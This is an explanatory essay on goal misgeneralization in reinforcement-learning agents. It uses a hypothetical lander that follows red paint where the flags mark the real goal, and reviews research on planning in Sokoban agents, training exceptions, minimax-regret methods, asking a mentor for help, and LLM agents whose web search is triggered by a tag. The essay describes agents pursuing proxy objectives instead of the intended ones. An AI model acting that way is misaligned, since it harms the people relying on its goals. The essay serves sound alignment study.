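A list can cover new situations only by being very long. On a grid of 400 squares, a table with the best move for every combination of craft position and target position needs about 160,000 entries. Ten possible obstacles, each present or absent, raise that to about 164 million. A short search program can handle all of these cases. A neural network can generalise between similar entries, so it would need far fewer entries than a literal table, but nobody knows how many situations it could cover without something that amounts to search.

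The forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes Paul Christiano's suggestion that gradient descent can make a part of a model intelligent only if that part is active in training. A malign failure therefore has to reuse something that training exercised, under conditions that make it behave badly. This limit applies to both kinds of agent. The lander flew to red ground on every training flight, so that behavior could be reused in this way. A route planner could be too, and because every flight exercises the same planner, it could become good enough to reach places the lander has never been.

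### Agents that learned to plan

Whether trial-and-error training produces planners is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires looking many moves ahead.

The agents in these studies belong to DRC, a family of recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. They learn by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a planner or an explicit model of how the game responds to their moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that one of them still rivals agents that have such a model, including MuZero.

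*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking steps raise a DRC agent's success rate, because they prevent it from making a greedy move before its plan has settled. The agent had also learned to gain time by pacing around the level. We would expect this from a planner, but behaviour alone can't rule out a complex set of learned reactions.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore looked inside the network. The researchers used probes to find representations that would be useful for planning, and traced how the agent builds a plan from them step by step, often extending several parts at once. They also tested whether the plans affect what the agent does. They describe the result as the first evidence from inside a model-free agent that it had learned to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*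 later reverse-engineered much of the mechanism, including the blocks of weights that construct the plan.

These results are evidence against the assumption that a network trained only on reward must be just a set of reactions, but they do not show that planning is usual. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* studied Sokoban because others already agreed that this type of network appeared to plan there, and the game penalizes players who don't look ahead. CoinRun doesn't require looking ahead, since running right and jumping over obstacles is nearly always enough. Barnett suggested that a small network could do well in his Keys and Chests environment by following a wall until a key came into view and then heading for it.

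The maze-solving network may be an example on the other side. The researcher who objected to after-the-fact reward functions doubted that this network represents a reward function and optimises it. The researcher thought the interpretability results were evidence against the idea but did not refute it, and offered to bet on the question.

Evidence of a plan is also not evidence of an objective. A plan in Sokoban represents where the boxes will go, while an objective, in the 2019 paper's sense, is what makes one plan score better than another. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* leaves identifying the agent's objective to future work. Its researchers released their trained agent partly so that others could study its goal, hoping that reading a model's goal directly would make it possible to detect and correct goal misgeneralization.

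If the lander made a plan before flying, designers could read it on a moon with a red crater and a blue pad, see where the route ended, and stop the flight before the craft moved. But on the training moons, where paint and flags always coincide, they could not tell from the plan which of the two had set the destination.

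## Training that separates the proxy from the goal

The designers can break this correlation by changing the training moons. If some moons have red ground without flags, or flags without red paint, an agent that heads for red ground earns less return on them, and training can correct it.

What the agent learns depends on which exceptions the designers add. If they add only moons with a blue, flagged pad and no red ground, a policy that follows red loses return. But a policy that lands on anything red or flagged still scores perfectly, and it could later land in a red crater. If they add only red craters, on moons where the pads are also red, a policy that lands only where the ground is both red and flagged still scores perfectly, but it would later fail to land on a blue pad. Moons with both a blue pad and a red crater penalise all three policies, provided the crater is sometimes nearer than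 the pad. The designers should also vary the colours of pads and bare ground widely, or the agent may learn to follow blue as well.

### How many exceptions are enough

Langosco and colleagues tried this remedy in CoinRun, where agents had learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. They trained several agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares helped more. With their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% would be about 2,000.

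Small departures from the usual pattern helped much less in the mazes. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was "quite large". This makes sense because an agent that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese. Varying the landing pads only from scarlet to orange would create the same problem, since flying to reddish ground would still work.

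Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares of distinguishing levels (those where pursuing the proxy can lose return), from 0.001% to 10%, in three simple maze environments. They used domain randomization, which draws every batch of levels from the same fixed mix. The table shows roughly what share this method needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
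|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The figures are rough, and the researchers tested no share between 10% and 100%. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of the levels meant to distinguish the goal from the proxy were impossible to solve because walls cut off the cheese, so the agent learned nothing from them.

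These percentages do not apply to the lander, because the strength of the correction also depends on how much return the red policy loses in each exception. If a soft landing anywhere earns half the full reward, the designers need twice as many exceptions to produce the same average loss.

The required share also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observation normally encoded the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's position in one. When the dish had only one channel, even randomised training was somewhat robust at very small shares, and adding channels made training fail more often. A large patch of paint beside two small flags would probably have a similar effect.

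Longer training helps a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement. The lander's designers would therefore have to try several shares and test each trained agent on new moons where the paint and flags don't coincide.

Developers should probably add exceptions, such as moons with red craters, early in training, because the maze agents of Brown and Young kept preferences from earlier training. However, the second stage of training in those runs contained only the new goal object, so agents lost nothing by keeping their old preferences. Late training on moons with red craters would penalise the old preference directly, so it might work better than that second stage did.

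### Regret

Adding exceptions by hand works only if the designers think of the right ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use a program that looks for levels where the current policy has high regret, which is the best possible expected return in a level minus the policy's expected return there. On a moon with a blue pad and a red crater, the best possible return is 1 and a policy that lands on red gets 0, so its regret is 1.

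Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest average return on a fixed mix of levels, while minimax expected regret searches for the policy with the lowest regret on whichever mix is worst for it. A program called the adversary chooses this worst mix. Suppose 1% of the training moons have a red crater and a blue pad.

| Policy | Average training return | Regret on an ordinary moon | Regret on a crater moon |
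|---|---|---|---|
| Follows flags perfectly | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows flags, crashes on 2% of flights | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Follows red perfectly | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |

The red policy again has a better average than the flag policy that sometimes crashes, but its worst-case regret is 1 against 0.02.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return at deployment is within ε of the best possible. If ε is 0.02, the flag policy that sometimes crashes meets this condition, but the red policy does not. A proxy-seeking policy could qualify under Theorem 1 when distinguishing levels were rare in training, but their rarity doesn't matter here because the adversary chooses the mix of levels.

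The proof takes three steps:

1. The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret at deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret.
2. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
3. A policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε, so at deployment it falls short of the best return by at most ε.

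The guarantee is weaker if the adversary is less effective. If it finds only mixes whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the policy could fall short by up to 0.07 instead of 0.02. The converse of the theorem also holds. If a policy stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix, its worst-case regret must be within ε of the minimum.

A lander that has learned to follow red would have regret close to zero on ordinary moons, where the pads are red, and regret of 1 on moons with a red crater and a blue pad. The adversary would therefore train it on the crater moons. The lander might respond by learning to follow blue paint, but its regret on ordinary moons would then rise to 1, and the adversary would bring those moons back. The adversary would run out of high-regret moons only when the lander landed between the flags whatever the colours.

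Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels where the agent scores lowest, but the adversary filled most of its collection with impossible levels. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the collected levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents learned so little that they did badly even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because no policy could do better on an impossible level, so its regret is zero.

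### Level replay and ACCEL

An exact adversary would have to search every possible level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate such an adversary. Researchers had mainly used both to make training more efficient and skills more robust.

The simpler method, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a buffer of levels (4,096 in these experiments) and switches between two kinds of cycle:

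1. In a search cycle, it draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, runs the current policy on them and estimates its regret. The policy does not learn from these runs. Levels with high estimates enter the buffer and displace those with low ones.
2. In a training cycle, it draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret. The policy trains on them, and the program updates their regret estimates.

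Search cycles outnumbered training cycles by about two to one. If one moon in 1,000 has a red crater and a blue pad, a batch of 256 new moons has about a 23% chance of including at least one. The red policy's high regret on such a moon puts it near the top of the buffer, and the craft can train on it repeatedly until the regret falls. In randomised training, the craft would meet that moon in only one batch.

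The other method, ACCEL, adds a third step. After each training cycle, it makes 12 small random changes to each level it has just used, runs the policy on the altered copies and keeps those with high regret. It could turn one crater moon into many, with different terrain and starting positions. In the main experiments, the changes could, for example, add a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but they could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

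Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The researchers tried a practical estimate, which is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level, and an exact value, which a separate program computes by solving each maze. In Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Such a program is rarely available for real tasks, so the researchers used it to simulate a better estimator than current methods have.

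### Where they worked and where they failed

In Cheese in the Corner, level replay and ACCEL both avoided goal misgeneralization with 1% distinguishing levels, about a tenth of the share that randomised training needed. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. At that lowest share, if each batch contained 256 new levels, an agent trained for 200 million steps would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels from the mix, but ACCEL could make many variations of each one.

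These methods took about twice as long to run as randomised training because they ran searches in addition to training, but the extra time does not explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, randomised training with 1,500 million steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most of the regret-based methods with 200 million.

Level replay can only reuse levels it has already drawn, so it fails when distinguishing levels are too rare. ACCEL has the same weakness if its edits cannot create them. When the researchers let the edits move the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. For the lander, the equivalent would be an editor that could repaint any ground and move the flags separately. Its designers would need to let colour vary, because the adversary cannot expose reliance on a feature that neither the training mix nor the editor changes.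 They would not need to know that the craft follows red.

The researchers also tested one agent from each version of training on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. More advanced methods generally produced agents that could handle more cheese positions, but some agents still failed at particular ones.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary randomised training when it used the practical estimate. The distinguishing levels had only three chests instead of ten, so agents seldom earned a high return in them by chance. The estimates of the best possible return were therefore too low, which made ACCEL's regret estimates unreliable for choosing which levels to keep. Level replay was less affected, apparently because it was less able to fill its buffer with the wrong levels.

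For example, on a crater moon, a red-seeking craft that has never reached the blue pad has a best return so far and a current return of 0. Its estimated regret is therefore 0, although its true regret is 1, and the adversary discards the moon that would have corrected the craft's behavior. Even if the craft reaches the pad by accident on 7% of flights, as in the invented test earlier, there is about a 48% chance that all ten of ten flights will miss it. The designers could avoid this by giving a separate autopilot the exact position of the flags and using its return as the estimate of the best possible return.

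### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that the reward remains correct in unusual situations. If the lander were rewarded for landing on red ground, as under the careless rule described earlier, the flag policy would have a regret of 1 on a crater moon and the red policy a regret of 0. The adversary would then train the craft to stop following the flags. Minimax regret strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded in unusual situations, so it cannot repair a reward that is wrong there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may well be wrong in such situations, and suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in them.

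The designers must also be able to train on the distinguishing levels the adversary finds, which usually requires a simulator or a learned model of the world. The adversary must be able to choose every situation the agent will face in deployment. For example, if the simulator has no dust storms, the theorem's guarantee does not apply to a moon that has them.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about the level. Suppose that on some training moons, fog hides both the flags and the paint, and the pad is equally likely to be on the left or the right. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5 on these moons. A policy that loses 0.5 on clear moons can therefore have the same worst-case regret as one that lands perfectly on them, so minimizing worst-case regret does not favor the better policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version of the theorem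 that allows for this problem, and note that refinements of minimax regret could address it.

### Asking for help

If no situation that separates the proxy from the goal is available before deployment, training cannot correct the agent. The agent might still avoid harm by recognising that a situation is unfamiliar and asking someone what to do.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that could ask for help in CoinRun. They trained it with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then ran it on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. When it asked for help, a second agent trained on moved coins chose its next action, standing in for a human expert.

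In one set of tests, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, such as whether the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The agent did better with any of the five than with no help, even when it rarely asked, and there was no significant difference between the measures. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin.

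The researchers then used a program that detects unusual observations. It worked better on the agent's internal activations than on the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up only a few pixels. However, asking the expert for help at random times did significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain, and about as well as using the detector. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the expert's actions than from the agent's ability to tell when it needs them. Random requests probably helped because some came before the agent had passed the coin.

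To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide when to request help, using levels where the coin had been moved. The program that received the image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received the agent's internal activations requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both programs did far better than the other methods, and better than the expert playing alone, but they are not realistic remedies because they were trained on the test levels.

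Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, no method that relies on that state can detect that the coin has moved. The evidence is indirect, because a program that does well by asking for help near ledges gains little from locating the coin. Testers could check by training a probe to locate the coin from the agent's activations.

The red crater would be a hard case for this method, because the craft has learned to approach red ground. It would probably choose its actions confidently all the way down and ask for help only if the flight failed to end as usual. Asking for help requires both an expert who can respond in time and a signal that appears before the mistake.

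### Describing the goal in words

The instruction "land between the flags" specifies the flags rather than the paint as the target, even if the two always appear together on the training moons. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Starace (2023) investigated whether language descriptions of the task could give agents an inductive bias towards the intended goal.

The agent has to learn what the words mean, either before the training flights or from varied instructions during them. If it receives the same sentence on every training flight, and every flagged pad is red, it could ignore the sentence or learn that "flags" means red ground. A language model that had already learned what flags are would have an advantage.

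An agent can understand an instruction and still not follow it exactly. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that accepts instructions as text or video. If the instruction is a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may punch the nearest animal instead. Such errors seemed to become less common with more training data, but the paper leaves careful measurement to later work.

Language models can also bring unwanted associations to a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* put a model in small grid worlds and stated its goal in the prompt. The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, but goal-like objects that had no use in the task still influenced it systematically. The paper conjectures that the model had learned elsewhere to associate keys with progress in games, and that the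 instruction did not always override this association. A lander with a similar background might associate red ground with landing pads before its first flight.

A language model could instead evaluate the agent's behaviour, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using such feedback in training. But if the model evaluated landings only on moons where paint and flags coincided, its feedback would reinforce the red policy just as the original reward does.

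### Features that stay reliable

Langosco and colleagues suggest another approach, which they did not test. An agent could train in several kinds of environment and learn to rely on features whose relation to the reward is the same in all of them. Researchers call this "learning invariant predictors".

Suppose the lander trains on two groups of moons. Flags always mark a pad in both groups, but red ground is a pad 99% of the time in one group and 80% in the other. Pooling all the moons would make red look like a fairly good guide. Comparing the groups shows that red's reliability changes while the flags' reliability does not, so the training method could penalise reliance on red.

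Invariant learning does not help with Barnett's original training moons. If every pad is red and no other ground is, the paint is as stable a sign of a pad as the flags are, however many groups the designers create. The method needs exceptions that are more common in some groups than in others. If red ground were a pad 90% of the time in both groups, comparing them would give no evidence against the paint, although the exceptions would still give ordinary training some. Invariant learning could also mistakenly reject a useful feature if something else made that feature's reliability vary between groups.

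### Remedies tested on language models

Few studies have tested these remedies directly on language models trained by reinforcement learning. The clearest test comes from Yang and colleagues, whose agents had learned to search the web when a maths problem carried a tag. The needless searches seldom changed the answer much. In the maths test with the strongest effect, accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a reward for correct answers did little to discourage the searches. A regret-based adversary would also have found little regret, because following the tag barely reduced the reward.

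Yang and colleagues therefore changed the reward. They used another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to classify each tool use as necessary or unnecessary, and subtracted 0.5 points for each unnecessary use. A correct answer earned 1 point. In that maths test, the search rate on tagged problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose to 92.8%. With the new reward, none of the three tags raised the search rate by more than 0.3 percentage points in either maths test.

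The penalty may have worked by making some existing training examples separate the proxy from the goal. During training, the tag appeared on factual questions, some of which the model could probably have answered without searching. A reward for correct answers did not penalise searching on those questions, but the new reward did, so the tag no longer guaranteed that searching was a good choice. However, low search rates on maths problems do not show that the model had learned when a search is useful, since a model that never searched would score just as well. The remedy also depends on the judge, which could rely on shortcuts of its own.

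The same experiments suggest that designers should repeat such tests as a model improves. The shortcut appeared only for web search, which the model had learned to use well. When the researchers put programming-related tags on the maths problems in training, the model made little progress in maths, and the tags seldom led it to use Python needlessly on factual questions.

More detailed feedback may not work as well on long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, discusses reward models that score each step of an agent's reasoning. Most of the evidence for these models comes from mathematics, where a judge can check individual steps. The review concludes that this evidence does not show whether these models can detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over many actions. For example, a craft heading for the red crater would seem to be flying well if each thruster firing were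 judged separately.
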